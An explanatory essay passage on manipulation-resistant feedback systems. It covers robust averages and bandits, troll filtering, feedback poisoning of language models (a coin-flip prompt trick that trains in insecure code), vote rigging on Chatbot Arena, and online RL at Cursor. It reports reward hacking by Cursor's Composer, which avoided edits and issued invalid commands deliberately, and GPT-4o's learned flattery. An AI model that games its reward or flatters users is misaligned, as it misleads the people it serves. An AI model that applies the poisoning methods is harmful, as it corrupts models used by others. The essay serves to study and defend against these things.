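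With six hostile ratings out of ten, the median is further from the honest view than the mean, because the hostile group has become the majority. No other formula based on the counts alone can reliably do better, since the same ten ratings might come from six unhappy customers and four friends of the seller. In the *Helldivers 2* protest, negative reviews from two days made up 76% of the reviews in the 30-day window, far more than any robust average could have resisted.

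The median can also hide a genuine problem from buyers. If three of the ten customers gave zero because their product arrived broken, buyers would see a median of 7.5 and not the 30% failure rate. Robust averages are also of little use for thumbs up or down votes. The median of such votes is whatever the majority chose, so a product with 51% approval would get the same result as one with 99%.

The account cap uses the voters' identities as well as the counts, so it can resist a hostile majority of ratings if they come from few accounts. If the six zeros all come from one account, the capped mean is 6.4 and the median of the five remaining ratings is 8. The cap has no effect on a crowd of real people with one account each, and its usefulness depends on how hard it is to create more accounts.

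### A budget for corruption

An average includes feedback on everything, but a shop that recommends one product at a time learns only how people respond to the product it shows. Likewise, a bandit algorithm observes only the payoff of the option it chooses. Its regret is the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Some regret is unavoidable because the algorithm has to try weaker options occasionally to find out which is best.

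Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme's 2018 paper, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, lets an attacker alter the payoffs before the algorithm sees them. If r is an option's true payoff in a round and r′ is the altered one, the attack's total corruption is

C = the sum over all rounds of the largest |r − r′| among the options

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, altering one round adds at most 1 to C. An attacker who alters 500 rounds therefore adds at most 500, whether those rounds fall within an hour or a year. Like the total distortion sT of an exponential average, C measures the amount of manipulation, not its timing.

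Without corruption, the algorithm's regret grows slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. An attack adds regret in proportion to C, and the amount also depends on the number of options and how close their payoffs are. The algorithm does not need to be given C in advance.

The algorithm runs several learners at different speeds. The fastest takes part in many rounds, and each slower one takes part in about half as many as the one before. A learner that sees one round in 1,000 will see only about one of 1,000 corrupted rounds, so the attack can hardly mislead it. When a slow learner has enough evidence to rule out an option, the faster ones must drop it too. The fast learners find the best option early if nobody attacks, and the slow ones do little harm in that case but eventually correct the others during an attack.

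This arrangement gets much of the benefit of inertia without making every decision slow. But it relies on the best option staying the same. The algorithm stops trying an option once it has ruled that option out, so it would not detect that a bad product had later become excellent.

The problem is harder for any algorithm when the true payoffs can change over time. Suppose the best option's payoff appears to drop by d and stay at the lower level. The decline could be real, or an attacker who can alter payoffs by at most C in total could be faking it by subtracting d each round. The data look the same in both cases until the attacker reaches that limit, after C/d rounds. An algorithm that can withstand any attack of size C must therefore ignore a real decline for that long. If C is 1,000 and the payoff drops by half a point, the delay is 2,000 rounds. A smaller decline takes even longer to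 confirm. Algorithms designed for changing environments can switch sooner, but then a smaller attack is enough to make them switch by mistake.

### Judging users instead of messages

For chatbots, a more promising approach is to look at everything a user has contributed. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta did this in their 2022 study *Finding the helpers and ignoring the trolls*, which was connected with the company's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Meta released the bot to the public that August and collected feedback to improve it. The researchers expected some users to help the bot and others to mislead it, the problem Microsoft had faced with Tay six years earlier.

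SafetyMix tests whether a model can learn the difference between safe and toxic language from a mixture of honest and hostile users. The test varies how the hostile users behave, so that a defence cannot do well just by recognising one kind of troll. Researchers used it to compare methods that judge each example separately with user-level methods, which also consider the user's other examples. The user-level methods worked best across a variety of these settings, and the results were similar on conversations collected from a deployed chatbot.

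A single message gives little evidence about its sender, because a wrong label may be a troll's lie, an honest mistake or a fair opinion on a borderline remark. Trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly, so a test that is weak on one message is much more useful when applied to all of a user's messages together.

Judging users on many messages can work much better than judging each message separately. Suppose a check flags 60% of trolls' messages and 20% of honest users' messages. Deleting the flagged messages leaves 40% of the trolls' messages and removes 20% of the honest users' messages. If every user has sent 20 messages and the check's errors are independent, excluding users with at least eight flags removes about 98% of the trolls and only 3% of the honest users.

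The advantage disappears if users send only one message each, as most of the English-language Metacritic reviewers of *The Last of Us Part II* did. A troll can also evade the hypothetical check by behaving well most of the time. If one in five of his messages is hostile, the check would exclude him about 17% of the time. He does less damage per message but can continue for longer.

A system that judges users responds slowly to newcomers, because it needs several messages from them before it can trust them. Established users can still change its output quickly. This works well if established users are the first to notice a genuine change, but poorly if the change mainly affects new users, such as a fault in the sign-up process.

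A system that marks a label as wrong because most other users chose a different one can also misclassify an honest user with better judgement as a troll. If trolls supply most of the input, the method may exclude the helpers instead. It needs some reliable examples, or an honest majority, to identify the honest group. This matters even more when a company collects only thumbs up and down, because a thumb carries less evidence about its sender's motives than a written message. Later attacks on language models exploited this kind of feedback.

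### A guaranteed limit on the damage

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a cleverer attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on what any attacker could do under certain assumptions. The attacker they consider sees the learner's state after every update and uses it to choose the next hostile input. Earlier guarantees of this kind, called certificates, covered attackers who had to poison the data before training began.

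At each step, the input is hostile with a fixed probability ε and otherwise comes from an unchanging distribution of honest data. The attacker can choose any hostile input within a set range. The certificate gives an upper bound on the long-run average damage, such as the learner's average error.

The calculation starts with a function λ (lambda) that assigns a number to every state of the learner. For each state and each hostile input, the calculation adds the current damage to the expected change in λ over the next update. The largest sum is the certificate. Over a series of updates, the changes in λ add up to the difference between its last and first values. Divided by the number of updates, this difference shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer, so the long-run average damage cannot exceed the certificate.

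Any suitable λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a limit too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, for which a computer can find a good λ efficiently. They do this for a learner that estimates an average and for one that uses a linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two groups by a weighted sum of their features.

The first of these is the exponential average with optional random noise added to each update. As before, a smaller step size does not reduce how far a steady attack eventually moves the average. In experiments with 20-dimensional data, carefully chosen noise gave a lower error than no defence. But noise that averages zero cannot cancel a steady push in one direction, so this benefit probably depends on how the simulated attacker behaved.

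In the linear classifier, inertia comes partly from regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Each update shrinks the existing weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. The memory length is therefore one divided by that product. The settings tried in the image experiments give memory lengths from about 3,300 to 6.7 million examples.

To choose among settings, the researchers minimise the ordinary error plus κ (kappa) times the certificate. A larger κ puts more weight on security and allows more error when nobody is attacking. They chose settings using some pairs of image categories, such as the handwritten digits 4 and 9, and tested those settings on another pair, such as 1 and 7. With 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of simulated attack did less damage than the certificate's limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but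 the gap could mean either that the limit was too cautious or that a stronger attack exists.

The last experiment is closer to how companies train chatbots. A reward model predicts how people would rate a chatbot's answers, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. The experiment used HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, an existing language model, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learned to predict the rating from them. Both the certificates and the simulated attacks showed that some settings left this model open to attack. Settings with lower certificates were more robust.

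The guarantee covers only the linear model, so it does not limit how far a chatbot trained on that model's scores might change. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning systems that use human feedback to future work. Their method also assumes that honest opinion does not change and that the attacker's share of the input never exceeds ε. A designer who expects 5% of users to be hostile could calculate a limit for that share, but it would no longer apply if an organised crowd supplied half of the feedback for a weekend.

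## Language models trained on user feedback, 2025 and 2026

A thumbs up on a chatbot's answer affects other people only if the company trains a new model on it and releases that model, whereas a thumbs up on Steam counts directly toward a game's percentage of positive reviews. Training and release can take months or a couple of hours, depending on the product.

### From a thumb to a new model

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models. Its engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users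 like it, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help measure.

A company can also train directly on the rated answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) works with individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from a reference copy of itself. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. With either method, the company can filter the ratings first, for instance by removing duplicates or ratings from suspicious accounts.

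Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has staff experts try the model, checks its safety and gives it to a small number of users. In the year to May 2025, it released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its model GPT-4o.

How much a coordinated group can influence a language model, and for how long, depends on how often the company retrains, how much weight it gives to user ratings and how much other data dilutes them. Suppose the company trains on ten weeks of ratings, and for two days a group submits as many ratings as honest users do. The group then supplies 2.8% of the ratings. If ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the group controls less than 0.3% of that reward. Its influence may end with the next update if the company starts again from the original model and discards the old ratings, but may last much longer if each update builds on the previous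 one.

This calculation treats the model as an average, which can be badly wrong for a language model.

### One user and a coin flip

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The model, not the user, writes the training answers, but the user can ask it to flip a coin and reply with either a true sentence or a false one, then upvote the false one when it appears. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the false reply 47% of the time, so one person could upvote 100 false replies in a day with a little over 200 prompts.

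The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, another small model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them hostile. The hostile examples promoted an invented animal called a wag, false financial news, or code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. The table shows how often, after training, the model preferred or produced the hostile content when the prompt no longer included the coin-flip instruction.

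| Hostile content | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| The wag is a real animal | from 5% to 65% | little or no effect |
| False financial news | from 34% to 81% | little or no effect |
| Code without the security check | up to 53% | 60% of solutions |

In two-way choices, a model that picks at random scores 50%, so the figures are less alarming than they look, and 53% for the insecure code means little by itself. The 60% in freely written code is much more serious, because that is how people use a coding assistant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something the model already does than replace what it knows. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were hostile, the model gave false content in only 16% of its free answers.

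The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, it was about 11% in two-way choices and 5% in free answers. The paper calls this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is far below the 65% for the wag.

The wag attack hardly changed the model's general ability. The model's score on a short test of school and university subjects stayed at around 60%. A company that checked only such scores before a release would not notice anything wrong.

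The most important result for inertia is that dilution didn't stop hostile feedback from changing the model. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up 39 percentage points from 34% with no hostile examples. In a plain average, a 1% share of the input could have moved the result by less than one percentage point. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. They attribute this to the hostile examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract them.

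As in Garvan's guessing game, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the input on one subject. If nobody else asks about wags, keeping ten times as much feedback or retraining a tenth as often adds no honest ratings of answers about them.

Limiting the number of ratings used from each account would do more. If the company used at most five ratings from one account on similar prompts, a lone attacker would need 20 accounts to contribute 100. An organised group of 20 people could still contribute that many in a few minutes. The company could also discard prompts that dictate the possible replies, but it would lose some honest feedback on games and role-play.

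It is unclear how much of this applies to a commercial chatbot. In the experiments, the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. The ordinary examples came from a public dataset, not from real users' ratings. A commercial model may also learn from several other rewards, some of which would penalise a false claim or insecure code. The dilution test stopped at 100 to 1 and measured only choices between two options. A product with hundreds of millions of users could dilute one person's ratings thousands of times more, and nobody has shown that a fixed number of examples would still be enough.

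### Flattery without an attack

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that feedback can mislead a model even when no group organises it. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

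One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others were meant to make better use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs reward.

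Collecting more feedback before an update makes a model more likely to learn a bias that most users share. Suppose people upvote an honest answer 50% of the time and a flattering one 55% of the time. With 100 ratings of each, random error is about seven percentage points, so the model cannot reliably learn which answer users prefer. With 10,000 of each, the error is 0.7 points and the preference for flattery is clear.

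The checks before release had a similar weakness. In the trial with a small number of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it had learned in training to please them. Automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

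By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flawed model for up to five days. They might have had it until July if OpenAI had waited for its next update at the usual pace.

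OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes the model slower to respond to feedback, because the company has to wait to find out whether users are still happy with the advice. The change should help if people tire of flattery or regret acting on it. If they keep enjoying it, long-term satisfaction will favor flattery just as thumbs-up ratings do.

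### Praise for harmful answers

Users also give feedback in ordinary conversation, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or rephrasing the question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large public collections of such conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

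In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used software to find more examples, and compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of two collections. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

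In some of these conversations, people praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage it to continue. A company that rewards praised answers would therefore reward some harmful ones. Nobody needs to organise this, since each person is pleased to get what they asked for, but a group that wanted to weaken a model's safety rules could do the same thing deliberately.

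The evidence has limits. The difference in toxicity was small, and in WildChat the praised prompts were also the best written on average. In a test on fully labelled conversations, the software found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the feedback using KTO. After training on feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B still scored 6.1 out of 10 on a set of short questions, but its score on harder, more realistic tasks fell from 26 to 21. Training on feedback from WildChat raised Mistral-7B's score on the harder tasks from −19 to 12. Both models did better on those tasks after training on a stronger model's answers to randomly chosen prompts, without any user feedback.

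### A leaderboard that remembers every vote

Chatbot Arena collects feedback to rank models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A high rank is valuable publicity for the company that made the model.

The ratings come from a formula for the probability that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

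R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model rated ten points above another is expected to win 51.4% of their contests. At first, the site adjusted both ratings after each vote by a step size times the difference between the actual and expected result, the same rule as in an exponential average. It later switched to the ratings that best fit all the votes ever cast, which gives every vote the same weight regardless of age. Counting old votes equally does little to make the ratings less responsive, because most entries are fixed versions of a model whose quality doesn't change.

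However, it does not make the ranking hard to manipulate. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025), from Google and several universities, simulated attacks on 1.7 million past votes. They assumed that the attacker could recognise one chosen model's answers 95% of the time and voted only when that model appeared. Their software reached about that accuracy for most models by counting the words in each answer.

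| Change of rank | Votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes that moved a model from second place to first were about 3.5% of the votes it already had. A small change in score can change a model's rank, just as it can change a game's label on Steam. The attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because the site picks the models roughly at random and usually doesn't pick the right one.

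In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid most of the wait for the target model to appear. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's position. For instance, a vote against the model just above the target helps the target overtake it. With 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.2% of the total, this method raised a model by around ten places on average, compared with about four when an attacker rigged only contests involving the target.

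Those figures assume that the attacker knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, an attacker who had to guess their names and knew only the public ratings gained about three places. One who also had the site's published record of past votes gained about five. In a separate test, adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

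#### Making votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts: training the software that recognises the models, obtaining accounts, and entering prompts or votes. If N is the number of actions and m is the number the site allows per account, the cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the software)

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the site had no defences, the attacker would need only one account and actions would cost almost nothing, so the total would be little more than the $440 for the software. A limit on votes per account raises the number of accounts needed, and a login makes each one harder to obtain. Most honest users already have an email address or phone number to log in with, though some might vote differently, or not at all, if they weren't anonymous.

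The site could also ignore repeated prompts. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost the attacker about $2.20 a prompt, because the software would need training on each new one. The 206,000 prompts needed to go from fifth to first would cost about $450,000. The attack may cost less than that, because an attacker might not have to retrain the software for each prompt. Min and colleagues trained a more general classifier that also worked on prompts it had not seen, and it correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30 answers they obtained from the real site.

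Looking for unusual voters helps against careless attackers. Min and colleagues tested a rule that suspends anyone who gives the same response 100 times in a row. It removed about 80% of the gain from an attack in which the user abstains whenever the target model is absent. Huang and colleagues compare each user's votes with the site's overall preferences, which catches an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent. An attacker can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking in those contests.

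To catch that attacker, the site could publish slightly wrong ratings and look for people whose votes follow the errors. Larger errors make cheats easier to detect, but they also put the models in the wrong order for every visitor.

Another defence discards votes that contradict past results. If the existing ratings give one model at least a 70% chance of winning, the site ignores any vote for the other. In Min and colleagues' simulation, the best attacks still raised the target model six or seven places. The rule would also discard many honest votes, since an underdog with a 30% chance should win three contests in ten. This would make it harder for a new model to climb if it was rated too low after its first few votes.

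By January 2025 Chatbot Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes from conversations in which a model revealed its name. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, the site's operators worked with them on further defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. Both sets of attacks were simulations, as were those in *LLM Hypnosis*, so they show only what a group could do.

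### Models that update within hours

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, learns from users much faster than ChatGPT did in 2025. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step of training.

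The reward comes from what people do with each suggestion. In a simplified example, accepting one earns the model 0.75, rejecting it costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Cursor says the trained version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that people accepted them 28% more often.

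In the same example, suppose honest programmers accept a certain bad suggestion 5% of the time and an organised group always accepts it. The average acceptance rate rises above 25% once the group supplies about 21% of the responses. Tab receives about 33 million requests every two hours, so no ordinary group could reach that share overall. But if only 100 honest requests involved an obscure piece of software, 27 hostile requests would be enough. Whether one batch would change the model's behaviour depends on the size of the training step, and Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the one in this example.

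In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, code edited by Composer was 2.3% more likely to remain in place, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came about 10% faster. These are the company's own figures, and the gains in quality are modest.

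Before each release, Cursor runs automated tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse than the last. The company also monitors how its model, Composer, behaves in use, which has revealed at least one fault in the reward. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward. The system also ignored examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor began counting those commands as failures.

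Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such faults easier to discover, since people trying to get work done soon notice when a model avoids it. This is a good argument for faults that annoy users, but a weaker one for insecure code that otherwise works, which many programmers would accept without noticing the problem. Users also seemed to like GPT-4o's flattery at first. Neither of Cursor's posts describes a test with deliberately hostile users.

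### Two hours or a month

The update interval affects how soon a company can fix a real fault and how long it has to notice an attack. Suppose one product retrains every two hours and another every 30 days, each using only the ratings from its latest cycle. For two days within one 30-day cycle, a group submits as many ratings as honest users do. This comparison treats the models as averages, so it does not cover a narrow attack like the one with the wag.

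| | Two-hour cycle | 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share of an affected batch | 50% | 6% |
| Time from start of attack to first affected release | up to 2 hours | 16 days on average |
| Time affected versions stay in use | 2 days | 30 days |
| Total, in full-distortion days | 1 | about 1.9 |
| Time from a real fault to a version trained only on later ratings | 3 hours on average | 45 days on average |

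Without any intervention, the monthly product does nearly twice as much harm in total, though the harm is much less concentrated. Staff can reverse this result because they have about two weeks to find the hostile ratings before anyone sees a changed answer. Even if they miss the ratings and recognise the problem two days after the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, restoring the old version limits the total harm to about an eighth of a full-distortion day. With the same delay in the two-hour product, a two-day attack is over and has done all its harm. However, the monthly product's 6% change is also harder to notice than the two-hour product's 50% change.

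This protection also makes the monthly product slower to adapt when something really changes. If the makers of a popular programming tool rename a command, suggestions that use the old name stop working. Users of a two-hour model could teach it the new name the same day, while users of the monthly model might have to reject the old one for weeks. Restoring an earlier version of the monthly product also discards a month of improvements from honest feedback, instead of two days' worth.

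A model can be released often and still respond slowly to new feedback. If it moves only 1/360 of the way towards the latest feedback every two hours, it has a time constant of 30 days. The two-day attack would then shift it by about 3% of the gap, but the model would also take three weeks to adjust halfway to a real change.

A company could instead keep the short cycle but hold all ratings for two days before using them. Staff would have time to look for a sudden campaign, but a real fault would take about two days to correct instead of a few hours. Cursor also has a technical reason to avoid the delay, because its training method works best when the ratings describe the version it is about to change, and after two days Tab could be 24 versions ahead. In the post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues warn that out-of-date feedback makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past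 the point where it helps. Training at once and delaying only the release would not solve this, because people would still be rating an old version.

A selective delay would do less damage to training. Cursor could use feedback from established accounts immediately and delay only feedback that came from new accounts or from a sudden rise in activity around one obscure piece of software. This would slow the response to a real fault that mainly affected new users, and a group could still get past the delay by first building up a record of normal use.
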